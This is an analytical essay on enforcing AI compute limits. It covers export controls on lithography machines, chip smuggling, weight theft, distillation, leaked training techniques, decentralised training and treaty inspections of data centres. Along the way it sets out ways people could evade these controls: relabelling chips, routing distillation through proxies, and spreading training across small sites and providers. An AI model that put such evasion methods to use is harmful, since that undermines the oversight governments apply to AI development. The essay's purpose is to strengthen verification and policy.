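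The American Enterprise Institute's estimate of how much China could make this way starts from ASML's sales. ASML shipped 129 suitable immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales, so they probably got about 90, worth $5–7 billion. Most of these can print at least 275 wafers an hour. A machine running nonstop at that speed for a year would make 2.4 million passes, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer.

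Ninety machines could therefore make about 216 million passes a year. A modern 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two, three or four immersion exposures each. At roughly 100 passes per wafer, the machines could process about two million wafers a year. *The Lithography Loophole* estimates "several million", which is plausible if factories print the coarser layers on cheaper machines. Actual output would be lower because no factory runs without stopping.

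Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, and Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that China's fleet of several hundred immersion machines can almost certainly print them. Their figures suggest that far fewer machines would be enough. If 80 large dies fit on a wafer and only 20% work, each wafer yields 16 good dies. Huawei would then need 100,000 wafers, which at about 100 passes each comes to ten million passes. Nine of the 90 machines could supply those while running at half their theoretical speed.

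So something other than the number of lithography machines probably limits Huawei's output. The same report repeats Jared Cohen's figure, from an article in *Time*, that China has only 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip ecosystem. Both numbers can be right if something else is scarce. Huawei also needs the same production lines for its phone processors, and SMIC needs other advanced tools as well as lithography. Memory may be the tightest limit. Dylan Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argued in September 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the bottleneck. They expected CXMT, China's main memory-maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. By comparison, 1.6 million logic dies would be enough for 800,000 accelerators, since each 910C contains two.

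These estimates will soon be out of date. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the US restricted HBM exports in December 2024, and Huawei's reported 800,000 AI chips for 2025 came mostly from wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. A stockpile can hide a shortage for a year or two and then run out. CXMT could also improve faster than SemiAnalysis expected.

On its own, a ban on selling China more immersion machines would probably do little to limit its AI chip output, since China already has far more of them than it needs to make those chips. Controls on memory would reduce output sooner. A ban on servicing the existing machines could eventually reduce what they produce, unless Chinese engineers learned to keep them running.

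### Whose permission does the chokepoint need?

The United States does not make lithography machines for advanced chips, so it depends on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of theirs. In January 2023 the three governments reportedly agreed informally to do so, but the Netherlands did not extend its own controls to all the relevant immersion machines until September 2024, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Existing controls also depend heavily on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. A company can buy a machine by saying it will make older chips, then later use it for 7 nm chips. The American Enterprise Institute instead proposes controlling machines by their measurable capabilities, such as how accurately they align successive layers, and refusing sales to all of China by default.

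The main proposal in Congress is the MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in April 2026. It would ban the sale and servicing of chokepoint tools in China, including immersion machines. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). If they did not, the US would restrict their equipment makers itself. The US has some leverage because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer.

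The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that if the act passed, the Dutch message to Washington would be "to not enforce it". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls already work and that "there is no leakage". His claim is hard to reconcile with the reports of Zeiss lenses in China, though nobody has publicly established how they got there.

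The act is not law. Its supporters have been trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might have to wait for amendments, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma had arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December.

Offense dominance hardly affects this dispute. A hacker might read the diplomats' messages, but the machines can't be exported unless a government allows it. The controls' weakness is commercial, since China provided about a fifth of ASML's revenue on the latest figure from IO+, and more than a third in 2024. A control that costs one ally billions while another ally gets most of the strategic benefit will always be under pressure, which Washington could reduce by sharing the cost.

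### Smuggling finished chips

A buyer who obtains finished chips does not need a factory. US rules require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. A buyer who cannot get a licence can try to buy through a front company in a third country. Customers can also rent chips abroad over the internet without moving hardware across a border.

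Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In the best-known estimate, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* still described the scale as unknown.

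Even the bottom of that range could be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on typical AI arithmetic, so 10,000 of them training a model at 40% of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. The median estimate of 140,000 chips would allow more than 4 × 10²⁶. These totals are upper limits for a single run, because smugglers' customers probably don't have all their chips in one building.

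Prosecutions cover only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. A Texas businessman and his firm pleaded guilty. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, under 4% of the median estimate for 2024 alone.

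The most prominent current case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Commerce Department investigators began examining it in 2024 because they suspected it of routing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, the month after investigators asked for its sales records. No charges or court filings were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Most of the account comes from unnamed officials.

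On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent 11 hours answering questions from two House committees. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, as saying that Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In his prepared statement, Huang had said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips. The committee's Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made.

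Chip controls can fail without a sophisticated cyberattack, because a seller may know which chips it shipped, and to whom, but not where they are a year later. Lithography machines are much easier to track, because there are few of them and they need regular visits from the manufacturer. Chips are small, number in the millions and work for years without such visits. A government that relies on chip controls therefore needs someone to count the chips in data centres after delivery.

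### Where the controls still depend on computers

Export control looks like a physical business of crates and customs officers, but computers run a good deal of it.

| Part of the control | What it relies on | What a successful hacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Denying EUV machines | A single manufacturer and a few hundred very large machines | Steal designs, which helps a rival only over several years |
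| Screening buyers | Company sales systems and government licence files | Learn which front companies are under suspicion, or alter a customer's record |
| Limiting what older machines can do | Locked software and withheld upgrades | Copy the upgrade or remove the lock |
| Banning servicing | Spare parts, trained engineers and diagnostic software | Steal the manuals and diagnostics but not the parts |
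| Tracing chips after sale | Serial numbers, shipping records and location reports | Make a missing chip appear to be in the right building |

Software locks are the most fragile item in the table. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted licences for software that could unlock older lithography machines for multi-patterning. The machines were already in China, so the rule could work only if their owners couldn't get or write the software. The American Enterprise Institute calls this and related measures "meaningful speed bumps" and notes that Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to build their own tools. If hackers can enter almost any supplier's network, a rule that depends on keeping an upgrade secret will probably fail soon after someone makes a serious effort to get it.

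Screening is easier to protect because honest parties run the computers. Officials can keep the list of suspected front companies offline, and exporters can store backup copies of their sales records under separate control. These records won't help if the first customer lied. A smuggler who breaks in benefits mainly by learning which lies have worked.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded, which would stop an occupier from using the factories. But if ASML can do this over a network, an intruder might be able to as well, and a false command could shut down much of the world's supply of advanced chips in peacetime. A safer design would also require someone in the factory to act, although an invader might reach that person first.

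Attackers can stop a chip factory without a special shutdown switch or any knowledge of how chips are made. In August 2018, a variant of the WannaCry virus spread through TSMC's factories and interrupted production after staff installed software for a new tool. Nobody had aimed the virus at TSMC. The company restored about 80% of the affected equipment within two days and initially expected the outbreak to cost it about 3% of that quarter's revenue.

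A deliberate attack could be much harder to notice. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory. If an intruder slightly changed the alignment or the amount of light at one step, wafers might continue through production for weeks before electrical tests revealed the fault, and the factory might then have to discard every wafer processed at that step since the change. Because one wrong setting may be enough, disrupting TSMC could be easier than copying it, which requires getting thousands of steps right. Foundries can limit the damage by isolating groups of machines, measuring wafers with equipment that does not share a network with the tools, and keeping trusted copies of their settings offline.

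Such an attack would also do little to enforce a limit on AI. It would cut the supply of new chips, mostly to companies that buy them legally, but chips already in data centres would keep working. A state with a large hidden stockpile would gain a relative advantage. Governments that concentrate chipmaking to control it should therefore hold spare parts and reserve capacity elsewhere, under the same export rules.

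## How much do stolen weights and spreading algorithms weaken control of chips?

Chip controls limit how much computation a country can do, but the capabilities of its AI also depend on software, which can cross a border in a file or in someone's head. The country might obtain a stolen copy of a model's weights, train its own model on the answers of a better one (distillation), or learn an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI training or use more effective.

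| What leaks | What the thief gets | Computation it still needs | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of one model | Enough to run the model | Usually months, until anyone can download something as good |
| A model's answers | Training data for the thief's own model | Enough to train a decent model first, plus a little more | Until a better model makes the data out of date |
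| Algorithmic insights | A cheaper or better way to build many models | Enough to train or run those models | Weeks to years, depending on when others find the same idea |

### What can a thief do with stolen weights?

A stolen model is ready to use, and the number of chips the thief needs depends on how much work it wants done.

A model with 200 billion active parameters (the weights used for each token, which in many large models are only some of the total) needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, because each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip delivers 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, it produces 250 tokens a second. This assumed speed is only a tenth of an H100's theoretical speed, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. An AI agent, a model working through a task on its own over many steps, might generate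 50 tokens a second, so one chip could run five agents.

| Chips | Agents running at once | Cost of the chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | $600,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | $30 million |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | $3 billion |

The thief can't run the model on many fewer chips than the first row lists, since a one-terabyte model fills the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The other rows are rough estimates. Agents also use computation to read, and one that reads a lot of code could use several times as much as the table assumes. Better techniques for running models would lower the numbers.

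Some harms need very few agents. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, 20 chips would be more than enough. Hacking also takes relatively few chips. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into a hardened network. If a stolen model performed as well and each attempt needed only one agent, 5,000 agents could make nearly 7,800 such attempts a day. Export controls will not keep 1,000 chips away from a determined government. Even the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 was 10,000.

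Scarce chips still limit harms that depend on the amount of work done. Half a million agents running around the clock would work as many hours as 2.1 million people with 40-hour weeks. That much labor would transform an intelligence agency, but it is small compared with the workforce of a large country. A thief with 1,000 chips could not use a stolen model to automate much of a large country's economy.

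Scarce chips also make it hard for a thief to build the next model. Training uses chips more efficiently than generating text does, so suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second during training. A thousand chips running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The stolen model could propose experiments, but they would compete with the agents for chips. Chip controls would therefore still slow a thief trying to overtake the laboratory it robbed, though they would do little to stop it from using the stolen model to attack a power grid.

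### How soon can everyone else get the same thing?

A thief's advantage over its rivals shrinks when a company publishes the weights of an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and the earlier date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests.

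On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the frontier, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 have been roughly two to six months behind at launch, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

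If someone had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day Anthropic released it, anyone could have downloaded a model with a similar score about two months later. Stealing a model before its release would give the thief a longer lead than Raschka's count, which starts only when the public can use the proprietary model.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete, and cites an average of four months from the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated that figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights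 came out. If the lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by around mid-2027, even if nobody steals Astra's weights.

These figures are also evidence that chips alone don't decide who leads. Amazon can buy far more advanced chips than Moonshot can, yet its best open-weight model is about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may have put less effort into this model, or Moonshot may have better techniques or have learned more from American models.

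Stolen weights can remain dangerous long after the thief has lost the lead they provided. A stolen model's ability to find flaws in today's software will become less useful as defenders fix those flaws, but if the model can help design a pathogen, it will remain dangerous even when it is years behind the frontier.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer does not need to break in or obtain the original model's weights, so even the strictest of RAND's security levels would not prevent distillation while the original laboratory sells access to outsiders.

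In September 2026 three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through several cloud services and resellers, used proxies to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes when a provider blocked one. The agencies say distillation let the companies develop models significantly faster and spend less on training. They call it the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government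 probably knew about it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the firms. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The ministries' replies differ slightly, because describing distillation as common practice does not deny that the firms did it.

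Some details in the advisory deserve caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates are wrong either way. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself said the figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts have put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

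Still, there is other evidence of large-scale distillation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might produce in a few weeks, so a company looking at one account at a time could easily miss the distillation.

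Training on that much data takes little compute. Suppose each exchange provides 1,000 useful tokens, for a total of 16 billion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 200 billion active parameters would need 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A hundred chips delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could do this in less than six days.

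But the distiller needs a good model to start from, as Kimi K3 illustrates. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which by Raschka's dates became available around 9 June 2026. Kimi K3 was out by 23 July, when *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but probably not to build one. Moonshot would still have needed many chips for the earlier training, which suggests that distillation helps a developer do more with a limited supply of chips but doesn't replace them.

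Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that distillation produces models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)), but he also said that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). This could happen if the copies do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work. The distiller also has to repeat the process whenever a better model appears, so it remains dependent on the company it is copying.

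The agencies want American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil the distillers' training data, but they could also mislead honest customers who were wrongly suspected. A developer could stop outsiders from distilling its best model by keeping it private, but it would lose the revenue from that model, and thieves would have more reason to steal the weights.

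### Why do techniques leak so easily?

A slow network link can protect weights, but not an algorithmic insight that may take only a few sentences to explain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that participants in its workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

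The study covers techniques for training models, improving them after initial training and running them more efficiently. Drawing on consultations with 20 experts, it identifies 44 attack vectors, or ways an outsider could obtain these techniques. Most also apply to weights. Six apply only to techniques, including getting employees to reveal information in conversation, exploiting former employees and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen.

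The experts worried most about people. Laboratories can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to know the techniques they work with, and they discuss those techniques with colleagues, write them down, give talks and change jobs. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some of these weaknesses, because attacks through former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts judged what is feasible, not how often each kind of leak happens. Still, their judgments suggest that stronger hacking would make an existing problem worse, and that a laboratory could lose its best ideas even if its computers were perfectly secure.

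The main defense is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection to match the five classes of attacker in RAND's earlier work. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the laboratory monitors information that moves between compartments. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the laboratory should learn only part of the secrets. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

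The burden on staff and research grows quickly at higher security levels. Level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. Level 5 bans remote work on protected insights and may involve living quarters on site. Strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. The experts mostly agreed that high security was expensive and necessary against the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about when it was justified. A laboratory loses more than it gains if it slows its own research by six months to protect a technique that its rivals will discover in three.

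Stolen insights also need chips to be useful. A thief that learned how to halve the computation needed for training would in effect double its supply of chips, so the theft would be more useful to a state with 100,000 chips than to a criminal group with 20. But the thief could reuse the technique in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

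Techniques for improving an already trained model are a special concern because they take little computation. A small group could apply them to weights that are already public, and chip controls would hardly affect that group.

### How quickly does a limit on computation wear out?

Better techniques weaken chip controls even if nobody steals them, because researchers publish ideas and rediscover each other's. RAND's report uses a historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If C₀ is the computation a result takes today, then after t months it takes

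C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 4.4 × 10²⁴. A chip delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so the number of chips needed for a three-month run would fall from about 32,000 to 1,400.

This result depends heavily on the halving time, and the historical estimate stops in 2023, before models that reason at length became common. The halving time may now be shorter if AI is speeding up AI research, or longer if researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

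| Halving time | Computation needed after three years | Chips for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | About 63 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,400 |
| 16 months | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 6,800 |

If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, a training run could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP result with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in a little over two years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the law allows the EU to update the threshold but contains no formula for doing so automatically. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would reduce the burden on developers of ordinary models but leave more powerful models below the threshold as techniques improve.

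The usual reply is that the leading developers advance too. According to RAND's researchers, the computation used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would be 125 times as big after three years, and they would also benefit from the better techniques. The group with 1,400 chips would match a model from three years earlier, but the leaders' effective computation would have grown by a factor of about 2,800 (125 × 23).

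This is a good reply if the goal is to stay ahead. A government with a large lead might use its better models to find software flaws before attackers do, or to develop vaccines. But the reply is weak when the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, because that ability keeps getting cheaper whatever the leaders do. It also fails if an agreement has frozen the size of training runs, since the leaders then can't use more chips to move ahead.

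A fixed limit on training compute would still let developers who obey it build more capable models over time. If a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP, a permitted run three years later would achieve as much as a run of about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's efficiency. To hold capabilities steady, the cap would have to fall by half every eight months, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips. A treaty might slow these efficiency gains, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers need chips to test new techniques, and a limit on frontier training could leave them fewer large experiments to learn from.

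### Could a developer spread its training over many small sites?

A developer that needs 1,400 chips might split them between several sites. Inside a data centre, chips working on the same model constantly exchange updates over very fast links. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this, so in decentralised training each site works alone for a while and then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

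*Covenant-72B* (2026) is probably the largest such run with a known compute total. Its developers described it in March as the biggest collaborative decentralised pretraining run to date. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Participants could join and leave freely, and software rewarded them for useful work. The developers compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. If an uncompressed update took two bytes per parameter, it would be 144 gigabytes and take more than three hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressed to about one gigabyte, it would take about 80 seconds.

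Even worse equipment can work. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. They got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as an H100 data centre would have. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports training a model with 100 billion parameters at about 65% of a data centre's speed. That model is larger than Covenant's, but the paper describes only an early stage of training. Pluralis has also tried spreading later training over Apple computers. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the company says the two main obstacles are slow, unreliable connections and mismatches between the software that generates practice answers and the software that learns from them.

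Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of xAI's Grok 4, and notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this gap staying large. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports Epoch's finding that decentralised runs have been growing twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. But decentralised runs would have to become 3.2 million times larger in that time, and there aren't enough volunteers with graphics cards for that.

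A company could much more easily spread training over a few very large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical network of sites drawing ten gigawatts in total. It could complete a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. This would help a company that cannot get enough electricity in one place, but it would not help much with hiding the training, because each site would still be an enormous industrial building.

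Small sites become a more serious problem as training techniques improve. Three years from now, 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP might reproduce a result that takes 10²⁶ today. That is about nine times what Covenant's contributors have already managed. At the 63% efficiency Pluralis measured, a three-month run would take about 2,300 chips instead of 1,400. A government could put them in 23 ordinary-looking buildings with 100 chips each. Its own staff and dedicated cables would be more reliable than volunteers on home internet connections.

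Rules that apply only to large data centres would not cover such a project. Cloud companies that check their own customers might also miss it, because a developer could rent a modest number of chips from each of several providers. Ansari reports that software for recognising AI training has reached 95% accuracy under cooperative conditions, but is less accurate when developers split training across providers. Regulators would need to add up each customer's use across companies, so the companies would have to share records and identify the real customer behind each account.

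The developer would still need 2,300 advanced chips, and a government that had tracked every chip since it left the factory could notice that they were missing. But existing records are far less complete than that, and 2,300 is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for one year's smuggling into China. A limit on computation can therefore remain useful against the largest projects for years, even as inspectors lose the ability to enforce it against small ones. How quickly they lose it depends partly on whether they can count the chips in the buildings they know about.

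## What can inspectors establish on site without trusting the computers there?

Inspectors can count chips without relying on anyone's software, because chips are physical objects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that a state uses its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no undeclared ones. On-site inspectors can help with both, but they are much better at locating chips than at finding out what the chips compute.

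### Declaring and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure that needs no new technology. Each government reports where its AI chips are and how many each site holds. A registry records the figures, and inspectors visit the sites to check that a random sample of the chips is there.

A state's declaration of its sites proves nothing by itself, but it makes cheating easier to recognise, because a large group of chips anywhere else is then a violation, whatever the chips are doing.

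Inspectors can also compare the declaration with factory shipments. Suppose chipmakers have shipped a million chips to a country, which declares 960,000 and says another 25,000 have worn out. The missing 15,000 are only 1.5% of the total, but if each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than four times the EU's threshold. Inspectors would also need to see the worn-out chips destroyed, or the state could report working chips as broken.

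Records of chips already in use are poor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's separate survey of large data centres matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. A registry that started with large gaps would therefore become more accurate as old chips wore out.

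Inspectors can next count the chips physically. A site with 50,000 chips, eight to a server, has 6,250 servers. If the state has secretly emptied 5% of them, inspectors who open 60 servers of their own choosing have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty. To catch the removal of 1%, they would need to open about 300. They have to look at the hardware because the host's inventory software could list chips that are not there. Checking labels is not enough either, since smugglers have already replaced Nvidia's labels. With seals, inspectors could avoid reopening the same servers on every visit.

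Counting the chips shows inspectors where the chips are, but not what they compute. The same 50,000 chips could answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon without anyone touching them.

### Power, cooling and cables

A state might also hide extra chips behind a false wall, but they would still need electricity and cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s, including their servers and switches, need about 150 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips should need about 75 MW. If its transformers and cooling plant can support 150 MW, inspectors should ask what the other 75 MW is for.

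Spare capacity may have an innocent explanation, such as a planned extension, so it is only a reason to look further. Inspectors can be more confident about the maximum number of chips a site can run, because its power and cooling limit that number. They have to find every incoming power cable and generator, and use their own instruments instead of the host's control-room screens. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a site's energy use to roughly estimate the FLOP it has performed, but warn that this may catch only large violations.

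Inspectors can learn more about what a site could do from its cabling, because chips need fast links to train a model together. They can follow the cables to work out which chips could operate as a single cluster. In one reference design for 8,192 chips, 256 switches connect to the servers and another 36 join those switches.

Scher and Thiergart would use this to restrict training. They suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer questions, because text takes little bandwidth. If each chip produces 250 tokens a second at about four bytes each, the group needs to send only about a million bits per second. A link ten times that fast would leave room for incoming questions, but an uncompressed update to a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would take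 3.7 days to send.

Compression weakens this limit. Compressing the update as much as in Covenant-72B's training would cut the time to send it from 3.7 days to under 40 minutes. For the compressed update to take a full day, the link would have to be too slow for the chips' ordinary text output. So a bandwidth limit can make distributed training slower and more awkward, but probably can't rule it out. Inspectors also see the network only during their visit, and the host could add a cable after they leave.

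### How often should inspectors return?

A state that knows when inspectors are coming can bring its chips back in time, so the dates have to be unpredictable. The table gives the chance that at least one randomly timed visit falls while the chips are away.

| Average visits to the site per year | Chips away for 30 days | Chips away for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 63% | 95% |
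| 52 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Arms-control treaties have usually allowed far fewer visits. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year for the other's whole arsenal. If inspectors spread 18 visits randomly over 50 data centres, they would have less than a 9% chance of visiting a particular site during a 90-day absence. Eighteen inspections were enough for New START partly because satellites can monitor missile silos all year, but they cannot show whether a server is empty.

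Inspectors could instead live nearby. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For up to 13 years, it let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 a year in the last five years.

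Watching the gate of a data centre would be harder than watching for missiles, because a chip fits in a backpack. Stealing chips in bulk would still be conspicuous. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips in their servers weigh around 160 tonnes. But parts also come and go for legitimate reasons. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Not every fault requires a new chip, but inspectors would have to match many departing parts to the registry.

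Resident inspectors can confirm that the chips have not been moved or rewired. They can't see what a running server is computing, but they can see when it is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the last resort. If a state and its inspectors cannot agree on how to monitor some chips, the state can cut power to those chips and inspectors can check that it stays off.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

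Outsiders looking for an undeclared site depend on signs that are harder to spot when the site is smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, measured in H100 equivalents.

| Number of chips | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
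| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

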